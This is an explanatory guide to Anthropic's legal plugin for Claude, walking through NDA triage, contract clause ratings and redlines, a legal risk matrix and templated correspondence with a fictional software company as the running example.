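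In the last version, the bank restores the carveout but adds a promise that neither company will recruit the other's employees for two years. The clause is unrelated to confidentiality, and Orchard's recruiters may never hear of it. It makes the NDA red even though everything else is in order. Anthropic advises deleting the clause. If the bank refuses, Orchard should limit it to 12 months and to targeted approaches, so that general job advertisements are still allowed.

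### The report and the suggested times

Claude's report starts with basic facts about the NDA and marks each criterion "pass", "flag" or "fail". For every issue, Claude then describes the problem, the risk and a possible fix. For the version without the prior-possession carveout, the report might read like this in shortened form:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classification | YELLOW |
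| Parties | Orchard Software and Harbour Bank |
| Type | Mutual |
| Term | 2 years, with 3 years' survival |
| Governing law | New York |
| Review basis | Playbook |
| Screening results | Standard carveouts: FLAG. All other criteria: PASS |
| Issue | The NDA has no exception for information the recipient already knew |
| Risk | The bank could claim that Orchard's existing knowledge is the bank's confidential information |
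| Suggested fix | Add: "information that the Receiving Party already knew before the Disclosing Party disclosed it" |
| Recommendation | Send to commercial counsel to review this one point |
| Next steps | 1. Counsel approves the added wording. 2. Orchard returns the redline to the bank |

The "review basis" line shows whether Claude used the company's playbook or the defaults, so a lawyer should look at it before the colour.

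In the last step, Claude recommends where to send the NDA:

| Classification | Recommended action | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve and send for signature under the company's delegation of authority | Same day |
| Yellow | Send to the designated reviewer with the specific issues | 1–2 business days |
| Red | Have counsel review the whole NDA and prepare a counterproposal or the company's standard form | 3–5 business days |

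A delegation of authority is a company's record of which employees may approve and sign which contracts. For yellow and red NDAs, Claude also names the reviewer if the company has recorded its routing rules. Anthropic calls the turnaround times typical but gives no supporting data, and they depend on how quickly the company's own staff respond.

### Where the rules conflict

A narrow residuals clause meets the conditions for green but is also on the yellow list. Suppose Harbour Bank adds a clause that covers only unaided memory and excludes trade secrets. Orchard can sign the same day if the NDA is rated green, but a lawyer must look at it first if it is rated yellow. Anthropic doesn't state which rule takes priority, so Claude could rate identical NDAs differently. Narrow residuals clauses are acceptable under the sample playbook, which favours green, but a company that shares valuable designs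 would be wiser to choose yellow.

Marking requirements have the same problem. Under the criterion on definitions, written confirmation within 30 days passes as standard practice, but the yellow list includes "workable" marking requirements. If Claude applies that list strictly, it will send many ordinary NDAs to a lawyer.

The lists of carveouts don't match either. The skill asks for five, the defaults for companies with no playbook contain four, and Anthropic's sample playbook has only three:

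| Carveout | Skill | Defaults without a playbook | Sample playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior possession | Yes | No | No |
| Independent development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party receipt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal compulsion | Yes | Yes | No |

This could change the result for the bank's second version. If Orchard had no playbook, or had copied the sample, Claude might conclude that the NDA contained every required carveout and rate it green. The missing entry for legal compulsion is more serious, because the skill treats the absence of that carveout as a reason to rate an NDA red. A company that copies the sample unchanged could loosen its screening without noticing.

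The sample playbook also requires mutual obligations without exception, which can work against a company that mostly discloses information. IP Tech Knowledgy's *The Problem with Mutual NDAs*, a law firm's article, argues that a company usually shouldn't agree to a mutual NDA because it will be the one disclosing in most relationships. If the bank offered a one-way NDA that protected only Orchard's information, Orchard might welcome it. Claude could still rate it red because the playbook requires mutual obligations, even though the skill's green rule would accept it as one-way in the appropriate direction.

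Some terms have no clear colour. An NDA that forbids sharing with contractors can't be green, but no yellow or red rule mentions it. An eight-year term is longer than the yellow example and shorter than the red limit. An NDA with compulsory arbitration in New York fails the criterion on governing law but could meet every green condition, because the green rule covers only the choice of jurisdiction. So could an NDA that requires the recipient to encrypt every message, because no green condition covers the recipient's duties. Claude has to use its own judgement in these cases, and a team that cares about one of them should write a rule for it.

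### Green NDAs and review by a lawyer

The most serious conflict is over who must check a green NDA. The green rating carries the instruction "No counsel review required", but Anthropic warns near the top of the same file that qualified legal professionals should review all analysis before anyone relies on it. The plugin's README has the same contradiction. Its example has the user approve green NDAs directly, while its disclaimer calls for review by licensed attorneys.

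The two instructions fit together reasonably well if a lawyer runs the command and reads the report, but they cause difficulty when a salesperson does. Anthropic seems to expect some users who aren't lawyers, because it also advises that counsel should review anything "the user is uncertain about". But a salesperson who sees a green rating has little reason to be uncertain.

A legal team could have a lawyer read every green report, which should take less time than reading every NDA. Or it could approve the rules in advance, let other staff sign green NDAs, and check a sample later. The second option saves more time, but it goes against Anthropic's warning, and an NDA wrongly rated green could bind the company before any lawyer has seen it.

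### What a team must decide for itself

A team can settle most of these conflicts in the NDA section of `legal.local.md`. Orchard's lawyers might write:

```
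## NDA Defaults
These rules override the plugin's own NDA criteria.
- One-way NDAs: green if only we disclose. Red if we disclose
  but the other side makes no promise to us.
- Carveouts: require all five. Prior possession missing: yellow.
  Any other carveout missing: red.
- Residuals clause: yellow, even if narrow.
- Marking: green if we have 30 days to confirm oral disclosures.
- Term over 5 years: red.
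- Compulsory arbitration: yellow.
- Green: commercial counsel reads the report before signature.
- Yellow: commercial counsel. Red: general counsel.
```

Another company could reasonably choose differently on almost every line. A supplier that only receives information might welcome residuals clauses, and a company that shares secret formulas might insist on perpetual protection for them. The opening sentence matters because Claude reads the playbook alongside the skill, and Anthropic doesn't explain which one takes precedence when they conflict.

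The team should then test its rules on old agreements. Anthropic's *Organize your legal workflows using Projects*, a guide to shared workspaces in Claude, recommends having Claude review three to five NDAs that lawyers have already reviewed, then comparing the results. The team corrects its instructions where Claude misses something or assigns the wrong severity. The same test works for the plugin, although five routine NDAs may all be rated green, which would show little about how well the rules catch problems. A better set would include a narrow residuals clause, a missing carveout and a hidden hiring restriction.

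### How the May suite limits green

In the May suite, Anthropic instructs Claude to check that the practice profile contains NDA positions reviewed by an attorney before it rates an NDA green. If the profile has none, Claude must use yellow, so that the NDA reaches someone who can decide. Anthropic's stated concern is that otherwise "a non-lawyer set the positions the next non-lawyer relies on". An outside security audit of Anthropic's skill noted the restriction on 13 May 2026, the day after the suite came out.

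Without a playbook, the February plugin can rate Orchard's clean NDA green under the market defaults. The May skill has no default positions on NDA terms, so the same NDA can't be green until Orchard's lawyers have set and reviewed their own. The lack of defaults also removes the conflicts between built-in rules, because the team has to decide how to treat residuals clauses and missing carveouts.

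If the practice profile identifies the user as a non-lawyer, Claude also asks before signature whether the user has reviewed the step with an attorney, and it must not continue without an explicit yes. If the answer is no, Claude prepares a one-page summary for the user to take to an attorney, including what could go wrong and three questions to ask.

The May skill is more lenient about the hiring restriction. Any term beyond confidentiality makes an NDA at least yellow, or red if the company's playbook lists the term as one it never accepts. Anthropic warns that Fortune 500 companies generally won't negotiate NDAs, and tells Claude to escalate the choice between accepting their form and losing the deal. A large bank might well present Orchard with that choice.

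These safeguards still depend on an accurate practice profile. When the profile has no position on a term, Claude asks the user for one and saves the answer for future reviews. A salesperson could therefore add a rule to the file that holds the lawyers' positions, and Claude cannot independently confirm who approved it. The legal team needs to control who can change that file.

Anthropic's wording is also still contradictory. A modified copy of Anthropic's README for the suite describes every output as a draft for attorney review, while the NDA skill calls green the only path to signature without lawyer review. A company that wants a lawyer to see every NDA can end each report with a standing instruction, such as to send the analysis and the agreement to the legal department for confirmation before signing.

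## How does it review a longer contract and propose changes?

Longer contracts vary too much for the fixed checklist Claude uses for NDAs, so with `/review-contract` Claude checks each important clause against the company's playbook.

Suppose Orchard Software is now the customer. It wants to buy a customer support system from Beacon Cloud for $120,000 a year over three years, and Beacon has sent its standard contract. Orchard has copied Anthropic's sample playbook into its settings file. The playbook has a standard cap of 12 months and a range of 6 to 24 months.

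### What Claude asks first

Claude first asks which side the company is on. The answer matters most because a low cap on Beacon's liability protects Beacon at Orchard's expense. The deadline affects which issues Claude puts first. With three days left, Orchard may have time to argue about only two or three clauses. Orchard's lawyer would probably name data protection as a concern, since the system will hold its customers' personal data. The business background affects the tone of the proposals. Anthropic tells Claude to adjust the tone depending on whether the other side is a new supplier, a strategic partner or a seller of commodity goods.

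Claude also identifies the type of contract, because different clauses matter in different deals. Ownership of intellectual property is critical when a consultant writes software for a company, but less so when the company subscribes to a finished product.

### Reading the whole contract before flagging anything

Anthropic tells Claude to read the entire contract before it flags any clause, because one clause can change the effect of another. In Anthropic's example, a broad limit on liability may partly offset an uncapped indemnity.

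An indemnity makes one party responsible for the other's losses when certain events happen, as ACC Docket's *The Fine Print Face-off of Indemnification vs. Limitation of Liability* explains. Suppose that in section 8 of Beacon's contract, Orchard promises to cover Beacon's losses if someone sues Beacon over material that Orchard uploaded. Section 8 sets no limit, but section 12 caps each party's total liability under the agreement at $120,000, and that cap may also cover the promise in section 8. A reviewer who read only section 8 would therefore see more reason to call in a senior lawyer. If section 12 included words such as "except under section 8", the cap would not apply to that promise.

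Lawyers can't assume either result. A liability clause can limit recovery under an indemnity unless it is worded otherwise, according to *Ironclad or leaky sieve*, an article on American sales law by the law firm BCLP. Common Paper, a company that publishes standard contracts, is more cautious in *Understanding the limitation of liability clause*, where it says the answer may depend on the wording of both clauses, the kind of damages and the governing law. Claude can point out that sections 8 and 12 affect each other, but Orchard's lawyer has to decide whether the cap applies.

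An indemnity can also undo a liability cap that looks fine. If Orchard had to indemnify Beacon for "any breach" of the contract, and the cap didn't apply to indemnities, almost every claim against Orchard would fall outside the cap. A reviewer who rated the clauses one at a time would mark the cap green and miss the problem.

Another of Anthropic's instructions fits awkwardly with this rule. For contracts of 50 pages or more, Claude offers to review the most important sections first and the rest afterwards. If Orchard accepts, its lawyer should treat the early ratings as provisional.

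### Six kinds of clause

Anthropic gives Claude detailed guidance on six families of clause.

A **limitation of liability** clause limits how much a company can recover when something goes wrong. Masuda Funai's *Limitation of liability contract provision enforced* recounts a case in which a firm called Environs had limited its liability to $70,000 on a hotel project. The structure had serious defects, and the county condemned it. The owner lost $4.2 million, but the court enforced the cap.

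Claude checks the cap's amount, whether it protects both sides, and which claims fall outside it. It also checks whether the contract excludes consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits) and whether the cap applies to each claim, each year or the whole contract. A $120,000 cap could allow Orchard up to $360,000 over three years if it applies annually, but only $120,000 if it covers the whole term. Unclear wording on this point can end in court. Proskauer's *Two reminders of the importance of clear drafting* describes one such case, *Drax v Wipro*, a dispute over a software services contract.

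**Indemnification** usually matters when an outsider sues. If a rival sues Orchard for using Beacon's system, claiming that the system infringes the rival's patent, an indemnity can make Beacon pay. Claude checks which events trigger the indemnity, whether both sides give one, and whether it has a cap. It also checks who controls the defence and who may agree a settlement, because Beacon won't want to pay for a settlement that Orchard negotiated alone. Finally, it checks whether the protected party must limit its own losses and how long the indemnity lasts after the contract ends.

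**Intellectual property** clauses determine who owns what each side brings and what they create together. Each party should normally keep what it already owned, so Claude looks for transfers broad enough to include the customer's existing property. Under "work-for-hire" terms, the company that commissions a work owns it from the start, and Claude looks for terms that cover more than that company ordered. Feedback clauses are easy to overlook. If an Orchard engineer emails Beacon an idea for a new feature, such a clause could give Beacon a permanent, irrevocable licence to use it.

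**Data protection** clauses matter because Orchard will still owe duties to its customers when Beacon handles their data. Claude checks for a data processing agreement (DPA), which sets out what the supplier may do with personal data. It then looks at transfers abroad, security, audit rights, deletion at the end of the contract, and other companies the supplier brings in to handle the data.

Claude also compares the deadline for reporting a data breach with the 72 hours in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The European Commission has proposed giving companies 96 hours to notify the authorities, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. On 20 August 2026 the proposal was still in committee and the 72-hour rule still applied, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*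 by the security vendor Bright Defense. A team with European data should check the figure in its playbook from time to time.

**Term and termination** clauses determine how long a company must keep paying for a product it no longer wants. Claude checks the contract's length, automatic renewal, and any right to end it without giving a reason (termination for convenience). It also checks whether a party in breach gets time to fix the breach, and whether the supplier must return data and help the company move to a replacement.

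**Governing law and dispute resolution** clauses affect the cost of enforcing the rest of the contract, because a good claim may not be worth pursuing in a distant court. Claude checks the choice of law, where disputes will be heard, any compulsory arbitration and its rules, and any waiver of jury trials or class actions. It also checks for a duty to try discussion or mediation first and a rule that the loser pays the winner's legal fees.

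The sample playbook has a position on each family, according to Anthropic:

| Clause | Standard position | Also acceptable | Escalation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Mutual cap at 12 months' fees | 6–24 months' fees | No cap; liability for consequential damages |
| Indemnification | Mutual, for intellectual property infringement and data breaches | Limited to claims by outsiders | One-way or uncapped indemnity |
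| Intellectual property | Each side keeps what it already owned; the customer owns its data | No entry | Broad transfers; work-for-hire terms that cover existing property |
| Data protection | DPA for any personal data, notice of subcontractors, deletion at the end, breach notice within 72 hours | No entry | No DPA; transfers abroad without safeguards |
| Term and termination | One year, with a right to leave on 30 days' notice | Several years, with a right to leave after the initial term | Automatic renewal without a notice period; no termination for convenience |
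| Governing law | The company's own jurisdiction | New York, Delaware, California, England and Wales | Unusual jurisdiction; compulsory arbitration in an unfavourable place |

Claude must also cover at least six other subjects: confidentiality, warranties, insurance, transfer of the contract to another company, events beyond the parties' control, and payment. It has only a line of guidance for each. The sample playbook has no positions on them for longer contracts, so Claude would have to rely on general commercial standards.

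The list has no entry for scope, delivery or service levels, although these often cause trouble later. In World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024*, a survey of 937 organisations, liability, price and indemnification were the most negotiated terms, but price, scope and delivery caused the most disputes. Respondents ranked scope as the most important term and liability ninth. Claude may still comment on a vague description of Beacon's service, because Anthropic's list is a minimum, but Orchard should add its own positions on scope and service levels to the playbook.

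### The colour rules

Claude gives each clause one of three ratings, and the rating determines what it writes next:

| Rating | Meaning | Anthropic's examples | What Claude provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Matches the standard position, improves on it, or differs in a minor and reasonable way | 18-month cap when the standard is 12; well-established jurisdiction close to the preferred one | A note, with no negotiation |
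| Yellow | Outside the standard position but within a negotiable range | 6-month cap when the standard is 12; acceptable but not preferred jurisdiction | New wording, a fallback, and the business effect of accepting the clause or negotiating |
| Red | Outside the acceptable range, on the list of escalation triggers, or a material risk | No cap; transfer of existing intellectual property; no DPA for personal data | The specific risk, market-standard wording, the possible exposure and the person who should decide |

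Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, a copy from February, has the same rules and examples as a copy that an outside directory marks as updated on 21 August 2026.

A term inside Orchard's acceptable range can therefore still be yellow. Orchard may accept a six-month cap without escalation because it is within the range, but Claude should rate it yellow and suggest asking for more. Panaversity's March 2026 lesson *Contract Review and Redlines* blurs this distinction. It defines green as including the acceptable range and yellow as outside the standard but within that range, so a six-month cap would be both green and yellow.

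The sample playbook and the colour rules also conflict in places. Claude's instructions give a one-way indemnity for intellectual property claims as an example of yellow, but the sample playbook lists any one-way indemnity as an escalation trigger, which makes it red. An indemnity from Beacon alone would favour a customer like Orchard, so Orchard should limit the trigger to indemnities that only Orchard gives.

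Notice periods for automatic renewal are ambiguous too. Anthropic rates 60 days' notice yellow when the standard is 90, which makes sense if Beacon must warn Orchard of a renewal. But if Orchard must give notice to stop the renewal, a 90-day requirement is worse for Orchard because it has to decide earlier. Panaversity's exercise follows this second reading and treats 90 days as a departure from a 60-day standard. A playbook entry should therefore specify who gives the notice.

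### Three caps, seen from both sides

Beacon might offer Orchard a mutual cap of 18, 6 or 3 months' fees. At $10,000 a month, this is how Claude should rate them under the sample playbook, first for Orchard and then for a supplier with the same written positions:

| Cap | Maximum payment | Rating for the customer | Rating for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $180,000 | Green: better than the standard | Yellow: more exposure than the standard, but within the range |
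| 6 months | $60,000 | Yellow: below the standard, but within the range | Green: less exposure than the standard |
| 3 months | $30,000 | Red: below the range | Green: much less exposure than the standard |

All three ratings depend on which side the company is on, so a wrong answer to Claude's first question could produce a neat report that recommends the opposite of what the company needs. The cap in the example is mutual, so raising it also increases what Orchard might owe Beacon. Anthropic still calls the 18-month cap better for the customer, presumably because the customer is more likely to make a large claim.

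The supplier's rating for the three-month cap depends on a sensible reading of the rules. Three months is better than the supplier's standard, which makes it green, but it is outside the written range, which would make it red. The same conflict arises if Beacon offers Orchard 30 months. A playbook can remove the conflict by stating a minimum cap for purchases and a maximum cap for sales instead of a single range.

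The contracts plugin in Anthropic's May suite deals with this more directly by keeping separate playbooks for sales and purchasing. Claude checks which one applies before reading it. The user's side "flips nearly every playbook position", according to Lawve AI's *Commercial legal*, a copy of Anthropic's README for the plugin. A team with the February plugin can get a similar result by adding two headings to its settings file, "When we buy" and "When we sell".

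The 12-month standard is close to market practice for software. In Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026), 96 percent of cloud service agreements had a cap of one times the fees. Only 2.5 percent had a cap of half the fees, down from 7 percent in 2024, so a six-month cap seems rarer than Anthropic suggests when it describes yellow terms as common in the market. These contracts all started from Common Paper's standard form, and many companies may have kept its default terms. But Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) similarly advised customers not to push for unlimited liability, and suppliers not to push for caps below 12 months' fees, except in extraordinary circumstances.

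The sample playbook has no position on secondary caps, which set a higher limit for particular claims. Legal Evolution found them in more than 32 percent of negotiated agreements, most often for claims about data, confidentiality and indemnities. Common Paper found them in only 6.9 percent of its cloud agreements in 2026. Orchard worries most about a leak of customer data, so it might add a secondary cap of 24 months' fees, or $240,000, for data breaches.

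### A complete redline

Claude writes a redline for every yellow or red clause. Each redline has six fields: the clause, the current wording, the proposed wording, the rationale, the priority and a fallback. For the three-month cap, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Section 12.1, Limitation of Liability |
| Current wording | "Each party's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim arose." |
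| Proposed wording | "Each party's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed **the greater of $120,000 and** the fees paid **or payable** in the ~~three~~ **twelve** months before the claim arose." |
| Rationale | A cap of one year's fees is common for cloud services and applies equally to both parties. The fixed minimum gives both parties the same protection in the first year. |
| Priority | Must-have |
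| Fallback | Six months' fees, with a minimum of $60,000. Senior counsel must approve anything lower. |

The fixed minimum deals with a problem that changing "three" to "twelve" alone would not fix. If Orchard pays monthly and Beacon loses Orchard's data in the second month, the fees for the previous 12 months come to only $20,000.

Anthropic wants proposals that are exact enough to insert into the contract and firm on the important points, but not so aggressive that they slow the negotiation. It also wants a rationale that the company can share with the other side's lawyers. The priority and the fallback are for Orchard alone. If a lawyer forwards the whole report to Beacon, Beacon learns that Orchard will settle for six months. Orchard should copy only the proposed wording and the rationale into the document it returns.

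Panaversity's lesson also has a sample redline for a three-month cap. The sample describes the cap as below the company's acceptable range, yet rates it yellow and calls the change a nice-to-have. Under Anthropic's rules, the clause should be rated red.

### What to insist on and what to trade

Claude sorts its proposals into three tiers:

- **Must-haves** are points without which the company can't go ahead. They include uncapped or seriously inadequate liability terms, missing protection for regulated data, threats to core intellectual property, and terms that conflict with regulations.
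- **Should-haves** affect the company's risk but leave room for negotiation. Examples are a cap within the acceptable range, the scope of an indemnity, flexibility to terminate, and audit rights.
- **Nice-to-haves** are improvements that the company can give away. They include a preferred governing law when the alternative is acceptable, notice periods, small changes to definitions, and insurance certificates.

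The strategy is to open with the must-haves, trade nice-to-haves for should-haves, and never concede a must-have without escalation. If Beacon had offered the six-month cap, raising it to 12 months would be a should-have for Orchard. Orchard could offer to accept Delaware law instead of New York law in return for the higher cap. Two yellow clauses can belong in different tiers, since a six-month cap affects Orchard's risk much more than an acceptable governing law does.

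Claude opens its report with the three to five most important findings and says whether it used the playbook or general standards. It then gives a clause-by-clause analysis, followed by a negotiation strategy and next steps. If the company has connected its contract management software, Claude also recommends an approval route based on the contract's type, value and risk.

### A separate score for risk

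The plugin's `legal-risk-assessment` skill is for a broader question: how serious is a legal risk, and who needs to know about it? Claude can use it for a contract clause, a threatened lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. It rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill* ties the severity levels to a share of the contract's value. Orchard's three-year deal is worth $360,000:

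| Severity | Share of contract value | On a $360,000 deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No material loss | No material loss |
| 2. Low | Under 1% | Under $3,600 |
| 3. Moderate | 1–5% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| 4. High | 5–25% | $18,000–$90,000 |
| 5. Critical | Over 25% | Over $90,000 |

The likelihood levels are remote (1), unlikely (2), possible (3), likely (4) and almost certain (5). Anthropic defines them in words, not percentages. For example, "possible" means that some precedent exists and the company can foresee what would trigger the event.

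Suppose Orchard accepts the six-month cap and a data breach at Beacon costs it $120,000. Beacon pays $60,000 and Orchard bears the other $60,000. That is 16.7 percent of $360,000, so the severity is 4. If such a breach is possible, the likelihood is 3 and the score is 4 × 3 = 12, which is orange:

| Score | Colour | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Green | Accept the risk, record it and review it every quarter or year |
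| 5–9 | Yellow | Reduce the risk, give it an owner and review it about once a month |
| 10–15 | Orange | Escalate to senior counsel, make a plan and consider outside counsel |
| 16–25 | Red | Brief the general counsel, executives or board at once, and hire outside counsel |

### Where the two schemes disagree

The contract review and the risk skill use the same colours to mean different things. A broad, one-way indemnity with no cap is red in a contract review, while the risk skill gives uncapped indemnification in a material area as an example of orange. The immediate result may be similar, because the contract can go to senior counsel under either rating. But a manager who has read only the risk scale could mistake a red clause for an emergency that needs the board. A team that uses both schemes should state which one a colour comes from.

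The ratings disagree a second time over Orchard's six-month cap. The contract rules rate it yellow, and the risk skill also lists a cap below the standard but within a negotiable range as an example of yellow, but the calculation gave orange. The example describes only the clause, while the score depends on a particular loss and how likely it is. Orchard's lawyer would have to decide which rating to follow.

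The score also depends on which contract value the lawyer chooses. The same $60,000 loss is 50 percent of one year's fees of $120,000, which raises its severity from 4 to 5. If the breach were unlikely (2), the score would be 8 (yellow) using the three-year value and 10 (orange) using the annual fee. Anthropic says only to use the "relevant" value. The percentages can also mislead when a product is cheap. A $2,000 loss is critical on a $5,000 subscription but low on Orchard's contract with Beacon, although Orchard loses the same amount in both cases.

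### Why multiplying the ratings can mislead

A remote chance of a breach that could ruin Orchard scores 5 (severity 5 × likelihood 1), the same as the near certainty that Beacon will send its invoices two days late (severity 1 × likelihood 5). Both get a yellow rating and advice to review the matter about once a month.

The ratings from 1 to 5 are ranks, like places in a race. They show which of two risks is worse but not by how much, so multiplying them has no mathematical basis, as Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues. Krisper also warns of "risk inversion", in which the smaller risk gets the higher score. Anthropic's scale allows this too. Take two risks on the $360,000 deal, with assumed probabilities because the skill gives none:

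| Risk | Loss | Assumed probability | Average loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major data breach | $3.6 million | 1% (remote) | $36,000 | 5 × 1 = 5, yellow |
| Billing dispute | $20,000 | 30% (possible) | $6,000 | 4 × 3 = 12, orange |

The breach has six times the average loss but gets the milder colour. This is partly because severity stops at 5, so a loss of $100,000 counts the same as one of $3.6 million. Cox's widely cited *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such tables can give identical ratings to very different risks, and that they can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Contract risks probably often follow that pattern, since late invoices are more common than ruinous breaches.

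The labels could also mislead readers. Anthropic's severity limits of 1, 5 and 25 percent rise fivefold at each step, while the ranks rise by one. Moving from severity 3 to severity 4 can therefore mean five times as much money but raise the score by only a third. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people. They found that a matrix is easier to understand when its labels rise as steeply as the underlying scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. In the first experiment, members of the British public answered questions about floods, so the effect on lawyers could be smaller.

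The matrix still has some use. Lawyers rarely have reliable probabilities for a lawsuit or a breach, and a rough scale at least makes them consider likelihood as well as harm. The matrix works better for deciding who should look at a problem than for ranking 20 problems. Anthropic calls the framework a starting point for companies to adapt, and its memo template has the assessor explain each rating separately, including the possible financial loss. Orchard could add a rule that any risk with severity 5 goes to senior counsel, however unlikely.

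Anthropic already makes some exceptions of this kind. It lists five matters for which a company must hire outside counsel whatever the score: lawsuits, government investigations, possible criminal liability, issues that could affect securities filings, and matters that need the board's attention.

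## How does it draft routine replies and other correspondence?

Most letters from an in-house legal team deal with routine requests. A former customer wants a copy of their data, or a supplier asks for proof of insurance, and the team has answered the same question many times. With `/respond`, Claude fills in the names, dates and facts in a template the team has approved, then gives the user a draft to check. Because Claude works from a template, two people who ask the same question should get the same answer.

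By May, Anthropic had renamed the command `/legal-response`. In a 12 May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *legal-response*, the procedure has six steps:

1. Claude identifies the type of inquiry from a word the user types after the command, such as `dsr` or `subpoena`, or asks for it.
2. Claude looks for a matching template in `legal.local.md` or a templates folder.
3. Claude checks for escalation triggers, which here are facts that make a template unsuitable.
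4. Claude asks for the details that the letter needs.
5. Claude fills in the template and presents the draft with follow-up actions, such as calendar reminders.
6. If the team has no template and wants one, Claude helps to write it and suggests saving it for next time.

If a team has no templates, Claude drafts the letter from a default structure. Nobody at the company has approved the wording, so a lawyer has to check the legal statements as well as the names and dates.

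### Seven categories of letter

The February version of Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill* divides the correspondence into seven categories:

| Category | What it is | Typical letters |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject requests | A person asks to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them | Acknowledgment, identity check, full answer, refusal, notice of extra time |
| Discovery holds | The company orders employees to keep possible evidence | First notice, reminder, change of scope, release |
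| Privacy inquiries | Someone asks how the company uses personal data in general | Answers about cookies, data sharing or children's data |
| Vendor questions | A supplier asks about its contract | Replies on contract status, amendments, audits or insurance certificates |
| NDA requests | Someone asks the company to provide or sign an NDA | Cover note for the standard form, acceptance with changes, refusal |
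| Subpoenas and other legal process | Someone uses a court's or agency's power to demand documents or testimony | Acknowledgment, objection, request for more time, cover letter |
| Insurance notices | The company tells its insurer about an event that a policy may cover | First notice, further information, reply to an insurer that says it may refuse to pay |

Anthropic lists 31 types of letter across the seven categories but gives sample wording for only two, a reply to a data request and a hold notice. A team that wants the full range has to write the rest, with Claude's help or from its old correspondence.

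Discovery holds, also called litigation holds, require more than a letter to employees. Panaversity's *Litigation Support, Legal Hold, and Canned Responses* explains that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably expect a dispute, which may be well before anyone sues, and that the company must also suspend automatic deletion. In that course, Claude also produces a list of the employees concerned, a tracker for their acknowledgments and a request to the IT department. Anthropic's skill covers only the notices to employees, so the user has to ask for the other documents separately. The IT request is the easiest to forget, but without it a server may keep deleting old emails that employees have been told to preserve.

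### What a template holds

The body of a template is ordinary text with blanks in double braces, such as `{{requester_name}}` and `{{response_deadline}}`. Anthropic advises teams to record each template's category and name, when to use it and when not to, which blanks to fill, what to do after sending, and the date of the last legal review. Its format for new templates also includes the name of the person who approved the text.

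The review date matters because a mistake in a template goes into every letter based on it. Anthropic suggests revising templates when the law changes and noting which passages lawyers keep editing. If three lawyers in a row rewrite the same paragraph, that paragraph probably needs to be replaced in the template.

For each letter, Claude must fill in the correct names, dates, reference numbers, facts of the case, applicable law, deadline and sender's signature block. It should calculate the deadline from the day the company received the inquiry. Anthropic's sample reply to a data request has a blank for the date of the request, which may be several days earlier if the request came by post, but no blank for the date of receipt. A team that adapts the sample should add one.

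Claude also adjusts the tone to the audience, the relationship, the sensitivity of the matter and its urgency. A sales colleague who needs an NDA might get two friendly sentences and the standard form. A supplier in a dispute with the company needs a more careful reply that avoids accidental concessions. Anthropic includes regulators among the possible audiences, but Claude should never give the user a finished reply to one.

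### When Claude should stop

Anthropic lists eight escalation triggers that apply to every category:

- The matter could involve a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation.
- The inquiry comes from a regulator, another government agency or the police.
- The reply could bind the company or give up one of its rights.
- Someone could face criminal liability.
- The media are involved or probably will be.
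- The team has never handled anything like it.
- The laws of several places apply and conflict.
- The matter involves executives or board members.

Some categories have further triggers. The entry for NDA requests comes from the May copy, since the February skill has no list for them:

| Category | Additional triggers |
|---|---|
| Data subject requests | The request is from or for a minor; the requester is in a dispute with the company or is an employee with an active personnel matter; a litigation hold covers the data; the data concern health, biometrics or genetics; the request is so broad that it looks like a search for evidence |
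| Discovery holds | The scope is unclear or disputed; the hold conflicts with a duty to delete data; related holds already exist; an employee objects to the scope |
| Vendor questions | The supplier disputes the contract or threatens to sue or terminate; the reply could affect a negotiation; the question is about regulatory compliance |
| NDA requests | The other side is a competitor; the parties may be planning a merger or acquisition; the NDA covers classified information or an unusual subject such as AI training data |
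| Subpoenas and other legal process | Always |

When a trigger applies, Claude has to stop, alert the user, explain which trigger it found and why it matters, and recommend who should take over. It then offers a draft marked "DRAFT - FOR COUNSEL REVIEW ONLY".

Subpoenas always go to counsel, however routine they look. The requested documents may include information about other people or confidential communications between the company and its lawyers, which the law usually protects. Some may be in another country whose law restricts handing them over. Claude can start the reply from a template, but a lawyer has to decide what the company will object to and what it will produce.

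The general triggers are so broad that they catch other categories too. A company issues a litigation hold because it expects a dispute, so a strict reading of the first trigger would stop every hold notice. Accepting another company's NDA creates a binding commitment, which is the third trigger. Anthropic almost certainly didn't mean to block letters it provides templates for, but it doesn't explain how Claude should distinguish them from letters it should stop. In Panaversity's worked example, which involves a $2.4 million patent dispute, Claude drafts a hold notice that the general counsel must approve, which is close to what Claude would offer after finding a trigger.

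For a lawyer working alone, a trigger may change little except the label on the draft. It matters more when a paralegal or privacy analyst runs the command, because the draft has to go to someone else before anyone sends it.

### An access request from Dublin

Suppose Aoife Byrne, an Orchard Software customer in Dublin, emails the company on 12 May 2026 to ask for a copy of her personal data. Orchard has answered many such requests and has an approved template. A privacy analyst types `/respond dsr` and pastes in the email. No trigger applies, so Claude drafts an acknowledgment.

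Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires Orchard to respond "without undue delay and in any event within one month of receipt" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels gives the example of a request that arrives on 5 March and needs an answer by 5 April. By the same count, Orchard must answer Byrne by 12 June 2026. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, but 12 June is a Friday.

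Orchard can take up to two more months if the request is complex. It must tell Byrne about the extension and the reasons before the first month ends, according to the Irish regulator in Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?*

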